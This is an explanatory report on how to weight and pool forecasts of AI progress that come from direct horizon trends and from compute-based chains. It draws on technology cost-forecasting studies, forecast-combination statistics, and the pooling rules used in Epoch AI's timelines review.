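Shared errors do not always affect both forecasts equally. Suppose flawed tasks had made past horizon growth look half a doubling a year too fast, and better tasks later removed the distortion. The direct trend would overshoot by half a doubling a year. If compute growth were forecast to halve, Whitfill and colleagues' chain would halve the distortion too, and overshoot by only a quarter of a doubling a year.

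The best weights change when the two forecasts take on different amounts of the shared error. If the chain takes on only half of it and all variances are still 1, the best weight on the direct trend falls from one half to one third. That weight becomes negative when the shared variance is more than four times var(*u*). The rule that shared errors don't change the weights is a fair approximation while compute growth is near its past rate, but a poor one after a large slowdown.

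### The record for other technologies

Outside AI, researchers have compared two similar methods of forecasting the costs of many technologies. Under the general form of *Moore's law*, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, which corresponds to the direct trend. Under *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. This corresponds to the compute chain, with production in place of compute.

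Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, hardware and energy. They fitted each rule to the data before a given year, forecast the later years and repeated this for every possible starting year. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

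They also tried a model that contained both time and cumulative production. It fitted the past well, but its out-of-sample errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. They saw this as a sign of overfitting and of how hard it is to separate the effect of production from other progress. Anyone who tries to estimate separate effects of time and compute from a few dozen AI models could run into the same problem.

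The reason the two laws perform so alike is an identity that Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cost falls exponentially at the rate *m* and cumulative production grows exponentially at the rate *g*:

cost ∝ exp(−*mt*)  and  production ∝ exp(*gt*)

Solving the second expression for time and substituting it into the first gives

cost ∝ production^(−*m*/*g*)

Wright's law relates a technology's cost to cumulative production, while Moore's law relates it to time. If production grows exponentially, the cost follows both laws, whichever of them describes the real cause. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case they studied, and concluded that their data contained too few exceptions to tell the laws apart.

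Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fitted both laws to six years of data at a time for 51 technologies and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors of the two forecasts were "highly correlated", and in the vast majority of cases both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The test of Wright's law used actual future production, just as the first version of the small model used the true compute path for the chain. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. A real forecaster would also have had to predict production, and errors in that prediction could easily cancel the small lead.

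Lafond and colleagues derived formulas that explain the result. In the simplest version, the expected squared errors *τ* years ahead are

Moore's law: *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Wright's law: *σ*² × (*τ* + (*τ*²/*m*) × *r*_f² / (*v*² + *r*_p²))

In these formulas, *m* is the number of yearly changes used to fit the law, and *K* and *σ* are the sizes of the yearly cost shocks that each law leaves unexplained. The growth rate of cumulative production averages *r*_p in the past and *r*_f in the future, and *v* measures how much the past growth rate fluctuated.

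The first term in each bracket, *τ*, comes from future shocks. Neither law predicts them, so they correspond to the shared error *a*. The second term comes from misjudging the slope. If production has grown at a constant rate and continues at that rate, the last fraction equals one and the two brackets are identical.

Fluctuating production growth would help Wright's law because it makes the effect of production easier to estimate. With five yearly changes and a forecast five years ahead, both brackets equal 10 under steady growth. If past growth had fluctuated by as much as its average, the bracket for Wright's law would fall to 7.5, lowering its RMSE by 13%. For solar panels, where *v* was 0.133 and *r*_p was 0.318, the reduction is only about 4%. In the solar panel forecast, Moore's law and Wright's law with steady production growth gave almost the same yearly fall in log price, 0.1213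 and 0.1209.

Cumulative production is also smooth, because each year adds only a little to a large total. The compute for a single training run is not cumulative and can jump, which should make its effect somewhat easier to estimate. But Whitfill and colleagues' reconstruction of OpenAI's total research and development compute is also close to a straight line on a log scale from 2018 to 2025.

Other studies differ on which law is better. Lafond and colleagues cite Alberth (2008), who found Wright's law vastly superior, and Magee and colleagues (2016), who found that costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. Lafond and colleagues took their own sample from published experience curves, many of them for chemicals, and kept only technologies with growing production. The sample therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an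 input stops growing.

Both kinds of forecast can also be biased in the same direction. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues made forecasts for six energy technologies from past starting points and compared them with costs in 2019. The methods included Wright's law, Moore's law and surveys of experts. The two laws did better than the experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. In the small model, a shared bias like this would mean that *a* is not zero on average.

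Separating the effects of time and production takes an unusual event such as the Second World War, when US military production first rose and then declined (INET Oxford, *INET Researcher Seminar*). Because production did not simply increase with time, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) could estimate both effects. It found that growing production experience and progress unrelated to it contributed roughly similar amounts to falling costs.

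If half of AI progress likewise depended on compute, an equal average of the two forecasts would perform well during a compute slowdown. Halving compute growth would cut the true rate of horizon growth by a quarter. On the log scale, that is midway between the direct trend, which would not slow, and a fully proportional chain, which would slow by half. But we can't infer the actual proportion for AI from wartime factories.

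The war also helped because military demand did not depend much on cost. In AI, better algorithms can raise revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Unexpected changes in algorithms and compute would then tend to be positively correlated, but the small model assumes they are independent. If *a* and *c* had a correlation of 0.5 and the chain again used the correct compute path, the best weight on the direct trend would fall from one half to one quarter.

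## How to set the weights with little data

To combine a direct trend with a compute chain, a forecaster has to estimate the variances and the correlation in the best-weight formula. The estimates can come from past errors, judgement or both. The methods differ mainly in how many estimates they need, which matters a great deal when the record is as short as it is in AI.

### Weights from past errors

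*Inverse-MSE weighting* gives each forecast a weight proportional to one divided by its past MSE. With two forecasts, the weight on the first is

*w* = *s*₂² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

This method requires an estimate of each forecast's MSE, and the weights depend only on the ratio of the two. If the first forecast has a past MSE of 1 and the second has 3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Both weights lie between 0 and 1, so the combined forecast always falls between the two originals. Wang and colleagues describe variants that use only recent errors or give older ones less influence. These suit forecasts whose relative accuracy changes, but they leave less data for estimating the weights. If each error counts 20% less than the one after it, even an endless record provides only as much information as nine equally weighted errors.

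*Full-covariance weighting* uses the best-weight formula with estimated inputs, including the error correlation. The table applies several methods to the invented errors from the first section. The two records differ only in the signs of the chain's four errors, which are reversed from one to the other.

| Method | Weight on the trend, opposite misses | Weight on the trend, similar misses |
|---|---|---|
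| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inverse MSE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Full covariance | 0.42 | −0.50 |
| Full covariance, moved halfway to equal weights | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Best-weight formula with the correlation fixed at 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Changing four signs moves the full-covariance weight by 0.92. A shift that large would be right if the forecaster knew the correlation, but four errors are too few to estimate it well.

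The high correlations that are typical of similar forecasts make this worse. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the large-sample standard errors of the estimated weights from *T* past errors are

full covariance: ½ √((1 + *r*) / ((1 − *r*)*T*))

inverse MSE: ½ √((1 − *r*²) / *T*)

The first is 1/(1 − *r*) times the second, so it is twice as large when *r* is 0.5 and ten times as large when *r* is 0.9. This helps explain why Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlation.

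When the forecasts differ in accuracy, ignoring a positive correlation between their errors sets the better forecast's weight too low, between one half and the best value. If one RMSE is 1.3 times the other and *r* is 0.5, inverse MSE gives the better forecast a weight of 0.63 instead of 0.75. A larger shared error moves the weight closer to one half. For example, if the trend's separate error has a variance of 0.5 and the chain's has 1.5, the best weight on the trend is 0.75. Inverse MSE gives the trend about 0.63 when the shared error has a variance of 1, and about 0.53 when that variance is 9.

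The third method is the regression that Granger and Ramanathan proposed in 1984, which regresses past outcomes on past forecasts. Wang and colleagues set out three versions:

- With no constant and weights that must add up to one, the regression gives the same weights as the full-covariance method.
- With no constant and free weights, it estimates two coefficients.
- With a constant and free weights, it estimates three. Granger and Ramanathan preferred this version because the constant can correct a bias.

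The second version is a bad fit for time horizons on a log scale, because the result depends on the unit of time. Suppose both forecasts are 40 hours and the weights add up to 0.95. The combined forecast is about 33 hours if we take the logarithm of hours, but about 27 hours if we take the logarithm of minutes.

The third version avoids this problem but needs more data. By the usual approximation, estimating three coefficients from eight observations raises the expected squared error by about 38%, compared with 13% for estimating one. The true increase would be larger for AI because both forecasts rise steeply, so each new forecast lies beyond the range of the old ones, where errors in the coefficients have the largest effect.

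A forecaster can correct a bias without changing the weights, by adding the average past error to the next forecast. That average has sampling error, so the correction helps only if the bias is larger than the average's standard error. If the combined forecast has an error variance of 1.5 and there are eight past errors, the standard error is √(1.5/8), or about 0.43 doublings.

### What an estimated weight costs

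The same reasoning gives a rule for when to estimate a weight at all. Because estimating the weight amounts to regressing one error on the difference between the two, the part that the regression leaves unexplained is the error of the best combination. Call its variance *M*, the optimal MSE, and let *D* again be the variance of the difference between the errors. The usual formula for the variance of a regression slope gives

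variance of the estimated weight ≈ *M* / (*TD*)

Multiplying this by *D* gives the amount that estimation adds to the MSE on average:

*M* / (*TD*) × *D* = *M* / *T*

Estimating one weight raises the MSE above its optimal value by a fraction 1/*T*. For *m* forecasts, Elliott and Liao give the fraction as (*m* − 1)/*T* and describe it as the best case for estimation.

Equal weights add (*w*\* − ½)² × *D*, so estimation pays only if

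|*w*\* − ½| > √(*M* / (*TD*))

The unit variances in the previous section's small model give *M* = 1.5 and *D* = 2. With eight independent past errors, the right side is √(1.5/16), or about 0.31. Estimating the weight then beats equal weights only if the best weight is below about 0.19 or above about 0.81. In the small model, a best weight that extreme means one forecast's RMSE is more than a third higher than the other's.

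The table shows how the range changes with the length of the record. The last column replaces 1/*T* with 1/(*T* − 2), which is exact if the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero.

| Independent past errors | MSE added by estimating | Estimation pays only outside | With the small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00–1.00 | no weight from 0 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.19–0.81 | 0.15–0.85 |
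| 20 | 0.08 | 0.31–0.69 | 0.30–0.70 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.36–0.64 | 0.36–0.64 |

The rule requires *w*\*, which the forecaster doesn't know. Estimating the weight and using it only if it differs significantly from one half can fail, as Elliott (2011) shows in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*. He simulated three forecasts with best weights of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and varied the size of an error that all three shared. When this error's standard deviation was 1, the plain average had an MSE 26% higher than the estimated weights did. When it was 4, the plain average did slightly better, although the best weights hadn't changed. A test on the full 80 observations still rejected equal weights in 36% of the simulations.

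The break-even rule explains the reversal. A larger shared error raises *M*, and so raises the error added by estimating the weights, but it does not change *D* or the error added by using equal weights. If the shared variance in the small model rises from 1 to 4, *M* becomes 4.5. With eight past errors, estimated weights would then not beat equal weights for any best weight between 0 and 1.

Longer records have often not been enough for estimated weights to beat a plain average in economics either. When Elliott and Liao repeated the earlier test on US growth forecasts with groups that shared more than 40 quarters, the plain average still did better in about half of the groups.

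### How many independent errors AI forecasters have

*T* is the number of independent errors, and the errors of forecasts for overlapping periods are not independent. Someone who makes a two-year forecast every quarter for six years gets 24 errors, but forecasts made one quarter apart share seven of their eight quarters. If each quarter brings an independent surprise and the forecast error is the sum of these surprises, the 24 errors determine the weight about as precisely as four or five independent errors would. The forecasts span nearly eight years in total, which is only about four separate two-year periods.

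METR's horizon series begins with a model from 2019, and a forecaster needs some of that history to fit the first trend. If the first forecast uses data up to the end of 2022, only two separate two-year periods remain through the end of 2026. If forecast errors are normally distributed, estimating the weight from two periods adds an infinite amount to the combined forecast's expected squared error. This is because the two forecasts might have almost agreed both times, and the estimated weight could then take any value.

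Shorter forecasts would provide more errors to estimate the weights from, but a weight that works for forecasts three months ahead may not work for forecasts three years ahead. Adding benchmarks doesn't help much, because the same few models produce all the scores. Errors from separate periods can also be related. If growth has sped up and both methods use too much old data, their forecasts will be too low in one period after another.

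Data for testing the compute side are scarcer still. In the audit by Costa, a preprint with an evidence cutoff of 12 August 2026, the split between closed and open-weight systems explains why only seven of the 62 selected systems have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon:

| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the audit | 27 | 35 |
| With a training compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
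| With a METR horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

No closed system released in 2026 has a compute estimate in the audit. The missing values are therefore concentrated among the newest frontier models, which matter most to a forecaster, and treating them as missing at random would be a mistake. Seven systems also give fewer than seven forecast errors, because some are needed to fit the chain. If a forecaster used the first four to fit it, three would remain to score it, all from a short period.

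The audit also found that the data came mostly from one source. METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 (73.2%) of the 71 quantitative events, which were mostly benchmark results. The record included 16 sources, but by a standard measure it was as concentrated as if it had about 1.85 equally represented sources. Mistakes in METR's tasks or scoring could therefore affect most of the record at once.

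Costa selected the systems for his own analysis and doesn't claim that they represent all releases. Developers have private records of their own compute and test results, so they may be able to score a chain that outsiders can't. Outsiders could get some of the missing data by running METR's tasks on the 35 open-weight systems, which would raise the number of systems with both measurements from seven to 42. Few of those models would be at the frontier, though, so the results would be more useful for estimating the link between compute and horizon than for judging the accuracy of frontier forecasts.

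### The weights implied by the one backtest

The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues reports an RMSE for each method but no correlation between their errors, so the best weights on compute and release date remain unknown. The equal-weight condition can be rearranged to show what the correlation would have to be:

*r* < (3 − *k*²) / (2*k*)

*k* is again the larger RMSE divided by the smaller. The second column below gives this limit. The other columns give the best weight on release date under three assumed correlations. The weight for zero correlation equals the inverse-MSE weight.

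| Route to the benchmark score | Plain average beats the better method if *r* is below | Best weight on date if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Through PC-1, the common factor | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Through Elo ratings | −0.31 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.55 |

The true correlation is probably positive on the two-step routes, because both versions use the same S-shaped curve and an error in it affects both forecasts. A correlation below −0.31 is therefore unlikely on the route through Elo ratings, so release date alone would probably have beaten the average there. On the route through the common factor, either could have done better.

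These weights are only illustrative, because Pimpale and colleagues averaged the errors over three test periods and six benchmarks. The formula also assumes that both RMSEs cover the same set of predictions, which may not be true here. The weights do not carry over to a full compute chain either.

In these results, the number of past errors needed to estimate weights depends heavily on how much the two methods differ in accuracy. If *r* is 0.5, estimated weights would need about 310 independent errors to match equal weights on the one-step route, but only about 12 through the common factor. Through Elo ratings, where compute did much worse, the large-sample formula gives one or two, though it is unreliable for so few errors. A forecaster with little data can notice that one method is far worse, but can't measure a small difference.

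Pimpale and colleagues published their code, so someone could rerun the backtest on a common set of models and calculate the missing correlation. That would be an easy first test of combining the two approaches, although it would still include very few frontier models.

### Shrinkage and judgement

*Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* describes the trade-off that motivates *shrinkage*, whether towards one half or another value chosen in advance. Equal weights minimise the error from random variation in the estimates but ignore the information in past errors. Fully estimated weights use that information but are more affected by random variation. A compromise can have a lower total error than either.

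How far to move depends on how much the forecaster trusts the starting value. Let *V*₀ be the variance that expresses doubt about it. The share of the way to move from the starting value to the estimated weight is

*V*₀ / (*V*₀ + *M*/(*TD*))

With *M* = 1.5, *D* = 2 and eight past errors, the estimated weight has a variance of about 0.094. If the forecaster thinks the best weight is probably within 0.15 of one half, *V*₀ is about 0.0225 and the share is 19%. An estimated weight of 0.9 would then become 0.58. If the forecaster instead thinks the best weight is probably within 0.3 of one half, the share is 49% and the final weight is about 0.70.

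You can also express the same doubt as a number of imaginary past errors. Wang and colleagues describe a method of this kind, proposed by Clemen and Winkler in 1986, that blends an assumed table of error variances and correlations with the observed one. In the example, a doubt of 0.15 is equivalent to about 33 imaginary errors, so eight real ones can't change the weight much. As the record grows, the real errors gradually come to have more influence on the weight than the assumptions.

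Some methods replace the least reliable estimate with an assumption. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* accounts for each forecaster's skill but assumes the same correlation between every pair's errors. This method outperformed the alternatives in tests on economic and experimental forecasts with short histories. Two forecasts have only one correlation between them, so the gain would have to come from choosing a sensible value instead of estimating it from a few errors.

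If the correlation is uncertain, underestimating it is safer than overestimating it. In the earlier example where one RMSE is 1.5 times the other, assuming a correlation of 0.9 when the true value is 0.5 makes the combined RMSE 42% higher than the better forecast's. The opposite mistake makes it only 5% higher. Forbidding negative weights prevents the larger increase. Wang and colleagues cite studies from 1992 in which regression weights with this restriction were at least as accurate as the simple average.

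Weights can also come from judgement. Bunn suggested in 1975 that each forecast's weight should be the probability that it will be the more accurate one. The forecaster starts with a belief, such as three imaginary wins for each forecast, and adds real wins as they occur. If the direct trend forecast then wins twice, its weight becomes 5/8, or about 0.63. This method works with very little data because it ignores the size of the errors, but its weakness is that a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one.

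A weight set by judgement has no sampling error, but it can be wrong. It beats equal weights whenever it is closer than 0.5 to the best weight. For example, a forecaster who gives the trend a weight of 0.25 does better than an equal average if the best weight on the trend is below 0.375. For the next few years, starting from equal weights and changing them only for a stated reason looks like the most defensible choice for AI. The inverse-MSE method can replace judgement once there are perhaps ten independent errors, but full-covariance weights and the free regression need far more.

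### Weights for different compute plans and ranges

The best reason to depart from equal weights is information about future compute. A combined forecast, in logarithms, is the trend plus a fraction *v* of the gap between the forecasts:

combined = trend + *v* × (chain − trend)

The fraction *v* is the weight on the chain. Expected squared error is lowest when the combined forecast equals the expected outcome, so *v* should be the share of the gap that the forecaster expects to actually appear.

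If the alternative to the planned slowdown is continued growth at the old rate, the share has two parts that a forecaster can judge separately:

*v* = (chance that compute slows as planned) × (expected share of the predicted effect if it does)

In the earlier example, the two-year forecast was 16 hours from the trend and 4 hours from the chain. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the combined forecast depends on them.

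| Chance that compute slows | Share of the predicted effect | Weight on the chain | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0.90 | 4.6 hours |
| 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 8.1 hours |
| 40% | 50% | 0.20 | 12.1 hours |

Equal weights suit a forecaster who expects about half of the predicted slowdown. They would be a poor choice for someone who has strong evidence of a chip shortage, or who has seen only one company's spending projection.

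The two parts depend on different evidence. Firm chip orders and limits on power supply are evidence about the first part. A slowdown at one developer is weaker evidence, because the frontier still advances if a competitor keeps growing. The second part depends on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved faster without faster growth in training compute is a reason to put this share below 100%, although experimental compute may also have grown.

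How far ahead the forecast is for affects both the gap between the compute-based and direct trend forecasts and the confidence in the compute plans. In the next example, compute growth is due to halve one year from now, which would cut horizon growth from two doublings a year to one. The forecaster expects three-quarters of the predicted effect if the slowdown happens, and is less sure of compute growth further ahead.

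| Forecast range | Gap between the forecasts | Chance that compute follows the plan | Weight on the chain | Change in the forecast if the weight moves by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | none | — | irrelevant | none |
| 2 years | 1 doubling | 80% | 0.60 | 0.2 doublings |
| 4 years | 3 doublings | 60% | 0.45 | 0.6 doublings |
| 8 years | 7 doublings | 40% | 0.30 | 1.4 doublings |

The compute-based forecast gets its highest weight at medium range, where the slowdown has begun to matter and today's orders and construction still determine much of the compute path. The choice of weight matters most at long range, where the forecaster has the least evidence for setting it.

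However, the chain need not get a low weight at eight years. Someone who believes that compute can't keep growing at its recent rate for that long should expect a slowdown by then, even without knowing when it will start. They would think a slowdown more likely over a longer range, and could give the chain more weight as a result. The trend is a reasonable fallback only if compute can plausibly keep growing.

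Elliott expects the choice of weights to matter less at longer ranges, because the unpredictable error that all forecasts share grows much larger than the differences between them. That holds if the gap between the forecasts stays about the same size. But a lasting change in compute growth widens the gap every year, so for AI the weights could matter more at long range despite the larger shared error.

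Outcomes with a wide gap deserve the most attention. The precision of an estimated weight depends on the sum of the squared gaps, so one outcome with a gap of two doublings is as informative as 16 outcomes with a gap of half a doubling. Even so, one such outcome should change the weight only slightly. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights and a doubt of 0.2, the gap is two doublings, and the outcome matches the chain exactly. With *M* = 1.5, the shrinkage formula raises the weight on the chain from 0.50 to about 0.55.

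## How to merge two probability distributions over dates

Forecasts of AI milestones usually come as probability distributions over dates, and a common shortcut for merging two of them is to average their medians. Even when neither forecast is uncertain, the result depends on an arbitrary choice between averaging dates and averaging horizons. Suppose the horizon is now 1 hour and doubles twice a year in the direct trend forecast and once a year in the compute-based forecast. The direct trend forecast reaches 16 hours after two years and the compute-based forecast after four, so the average date is three years away. Averaging the two horizons on a log scale instead gives 1.5 doublings a year, which reaches 16 hours after two years and eight months.

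The median also doesn't show how wide the range is. For example, Lifland's adjustment of the AI Futures Model's dates moved the 90th percentile far more than the median. To combine such forecasts, we need a rule that uses the whole distribution.

### Three pooling rules

Let *F*₁(*t*) and *F*₂(*t*) be the probabilities, under the first and second forecasts, that the milestone arrives by date *t*. Let *w* be the weight on the first forecast.

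The *linear pool* averages the probabilities at each date:

*F*(*t*) = *w* *F*₁(*t*) + (1 − *w*) *F*₂(*t*)

This is the correct calculation if exactly one of the two models is right and *w* is the chance that it is the first.

The *geometric mean of odds* works with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3. At each date, the pooled odds are

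odds(*t*) = odds₁(*t*)^*w* × odds₂(*t*)^(1 − *w*)

*Quantile averaging* averages dates instead of probabilities. If one forecast reaches a cumulative probability of 10% in 2028 and the other in 2032, the equally weighted pool reaches it in 2030. The pool's median is the average of the two medians.

The table shows the results of applying the rules, with equal weights, to two invented normal distributions. The early forecast has a mean at the start of 2030 and a standard deviation of 2 years, and the late forecast has a mean at the start of 2038 and a standard deviation of 4 years. Dates are in decimal years, so 2032.5 is the middle of 2032.

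| | Chance by start of 2030 | Chance by start of 2038 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 50% | over 99.9% | 2027.4 | 2030.0 | 2032.6 |
| Late forecast | 2% | 50% | 2032.9 | 2038.0 | 2043.1 |
| Linear pool | 26% | 75% | 2028.3 | 2032.7 | 2041.4 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 99% | 2029.6 | 2032.7 | 2035.3 |
| Quantile averaging | 9% | 91% | 2030.2 | 2034.0 | 2037.8 |

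Only quantile averaging puts the median at 2034, halfway between the two original medians. The other rules put it around September 2032. The early forecast has 91% of its probability before then, and the late one has 9%. This date is closer to the early median because the early forecast is more concentrated.

The biggest differences are in the tails. The late forecast gives a 50% chance that the milestone comes after the start of 2038, and the linear pool gives about 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives less than 1%, because the early forecast's odds against such a late date are more than 30,000 to 1. This rule therefore works badly if one model has an unrealistically narrow range.

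### Why the linear pool is wide

The linear pool has the widest range because its variance includes the disagreement between the forecasts. Drawing a date from the pool amounts to picking one of the forecasts at random and drawing a date from it. If forecast *i* has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², its dates have an average squared distance of σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ)² from the pooled mean μ. Averaging over the two forecasts gives

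variance of the linear pool = *w*σ₁² + (1 − *w*)σ₂² + *w*(1 − *w*)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

The first two terms are the average variance, and the last is the spread between the means. In the example, the average variance is (4 + 16)/2 = 10 and the spread is 8²/4 = 16. The total variance is 26, more than half of which comes from disagreement between the two forecasts, and the standard deviation is about 5.1 years.

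Quantile averaging doesn't add the disagreement between the two forecasts to the spread of the combined forecast. When both forecasts are normal, the combined forecast is also normal, and its standard deviation is the average of the two, here 3 years. Quantile averaging gives the same mean as the linear pool and never a larger variance. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains both properties for models of infectious disease.

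### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For dates, this means 10% of milestones arrive before the forecaster's 10th percentile, half before the median, and so on. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proves that a linear pool of two different calibrated forecasts is not calibrated, and that its ranges are too wide.

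Their proof is short. Let *Z* be the probability that a forecast had given to the milestone arriving by the date on which it did arrive. Over many milestones, a calibrated forecaster's values of *Z* spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. The linear pool's *Z* is the weighted average of the two individual values. With equal weights, its variance is

(1/12) × (1 + *r*)/2

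where *r* is the correlation between the two values. Unless *r* is 1, this is less than 1/12, so outcomes fall in the middle of the pooled range too often. If the two values are independent, the pool's 80% range contains the outcome 96% of the time.

Gneiting and Ranjan also proved that a linear pool is at least as wide, in this sense, as the narrowest forecast in it. This is useful when the individual forecasts are overconfident, and Gneiting and Ranjan think it partly explains why linear pools have done well in practice. But if every forecast is too wide, the pool will be too wide whatever weights are used.

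Single probabilities have the same problem. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that any weighted average of different calibrated probabilities is uncalibrated. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters with independent evidence each reach 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so both together give odds of 49/9, or 84%. If the forecasters used the same evidence, 70% is correct. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give 70% in either case, so using them when forecasts agree amounts to assuming that the evidence is fully shared.

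Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy, the *beta-transformed linear pool*, passes the pooled probability through an adjustable curve that can narrow or widen the distribution. The curve has two parameters in addition to the pool's weight, and estimating all three requires past forecasts.

In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on forecasts of when an event will happen. They simulated two sources that each knew a different part of what determined the date. With 1,000 past cases, combining the sources usually beat the better one. With 20, it did so only if the sources were about equally informative. If one source was much better, every combination they estimated did worse than that source alone, and the three-parameter methods did worst.

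They then forecast the first hard freeze of autumn at 103 places in Norway and nearby areas, using one seasonal and one shorter-range weather forecast. For each year, they had 19 other years to learn from. The table gives the average error of the forecast probabilities.

| Forecast | Error score |
|---|---|
| Seasonal forecast alone | 0.0748 |
| Shorter-range forecast alone | 0.0854 |
| Linear pool, estimated weight | 0.0723 |
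| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.0747 |
| Beta-transformed pool, three parameters | 0.0760 |

The estimated linear pool improved on the seasonal forecast by about 3%, and using equal weights instead hardly changed the score. The beta-transformed pool did slightly worse than the seasonal forecast, probably because 19 years of data were too few to estimate its parameters. AI forecasters have far fewer resolved milestones than that, so they can't estimate a correction like this and have to choose a pooling rule by reasoning about which one suits their forecasts.

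### Choosing a rule when the evidence overlaps

When forecasters have no track record, Howerton and colleagues suggest asking why their forecasts differ. If the forecasts represent different possible futures, the linear pool is appropriate because it keeps both. If they are noisy estimates of the same thing, quantile averaging is better because it removes the noise.

In their simulated epidemics, when models disagreed about whether immunity fades, some predicted one wave of infections and others predicted continuing infection. Quantile averaging put a peak in probability between these outcomes, where few of the simulated epidemics ended up. The linear pool scored better for 84% of simulated outcomes. When the models predicted the size of the epidemic's peak, they differed mainly in their estimates of the transmission rate. If the true rate was the average of those estimates, quantile averaging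 did better in 71% of cases.

Evidence from real forecasts doesn't favour one rule either. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) favours averaging quantiles for professional forecasts of US growth and inflation. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that linear pools tend to be too wide for short-term disease forecasts. But for longer-term COVID-19 projections, where individual models were more overconfident, a linear pool that left out the most extreme values did best.

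Overlapping evidence makes the choice of merging rule less important if both forecasts have well-calibrated ranges, but the overlap is a bigger problem if both are overconfident. Suppose two forecasts each have a stated standard deviation of 1 year, and their errors are normally distributed, equally large, and have correlation *r*. The table compares the standard deviation that the combined forecast should have with the one each rule typically gives. In the lower half of the table, the true errors are 1.5 times as large as stated.

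| Stated ranges | Error correlation *r* | Correct standard deviation | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Too narrow | 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Too narrow | 0.9 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the linear pool nearly makes up for the overconfidence, because forecasts with large errors tend to disagree and the disagreement widens the pool. At a correlation of 0.9, the forecasts usually miss in the same direction, so pooling them widens the range very little. The forecaster then has to widen both ranges before pooling them. When both forecasts have the same spread, as here, the geometric mean of odds gives about the same range as quantile averaging.

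A direct trend and a compute chain differ for both of Howerton and colleagues' reasons. Some differences are noise. Trend lines fitted to different periods, or chains with different estimates of the same multiplier, are noisy versions of one forecast, so quantile averaging suits them. Other differences come from uncertainty about which future will happen, such as whether compute growth will slow. A sensible procedure is to build one distribution for continued growth and another for a slowdown, using quantile averaging within each, and then combine the two in a linear pool, weighting the slowdown distribution by the probability that compute growth slows. Uncertainty about how strongly a slowdown would affect capability belongs inside the slowdown distribution.

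### Epoch AI's 2023 review

A 2023 review by Epoch AI is the best-known attempt to pool AI timelines. It covered forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and of *transformative AI*, usually defined as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It pooled five forecasts based on explicit models separately from five based on judgement.

The model with the most weight was Cotra's biological anchors, which derives a date from compute estimates. It first estimates how much computation training a transformative AI would take, using comparisons with biology. These include the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, the computation evolution needed to produce the brain, and the sizes of the brain and the genome. The estimates run from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations, and Cotra weighted the comparisons to get one distribution. The model then estimates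 when someone could afford that much training by projecting algorithmic progress, hardware prices and developers' willingness to spend.

Most of the remaining weight went to models that don't extend a capability trend. Davidson's *semi-informative priors* model treats AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next one will succeed. It generalises Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures, mainly by assuming a much lower chance of success at the first attempt. Another model counts how often the economy has moved to a faster mode of growth. A third extrapolates the number of research insights, and the last forecasts when scientists could emulate a whole human brain. The review is therefore a test case for pooling rules, but not for combining a compute chain with a direct capability trend.

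| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Economic growth modes | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Research insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Published linear pool | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

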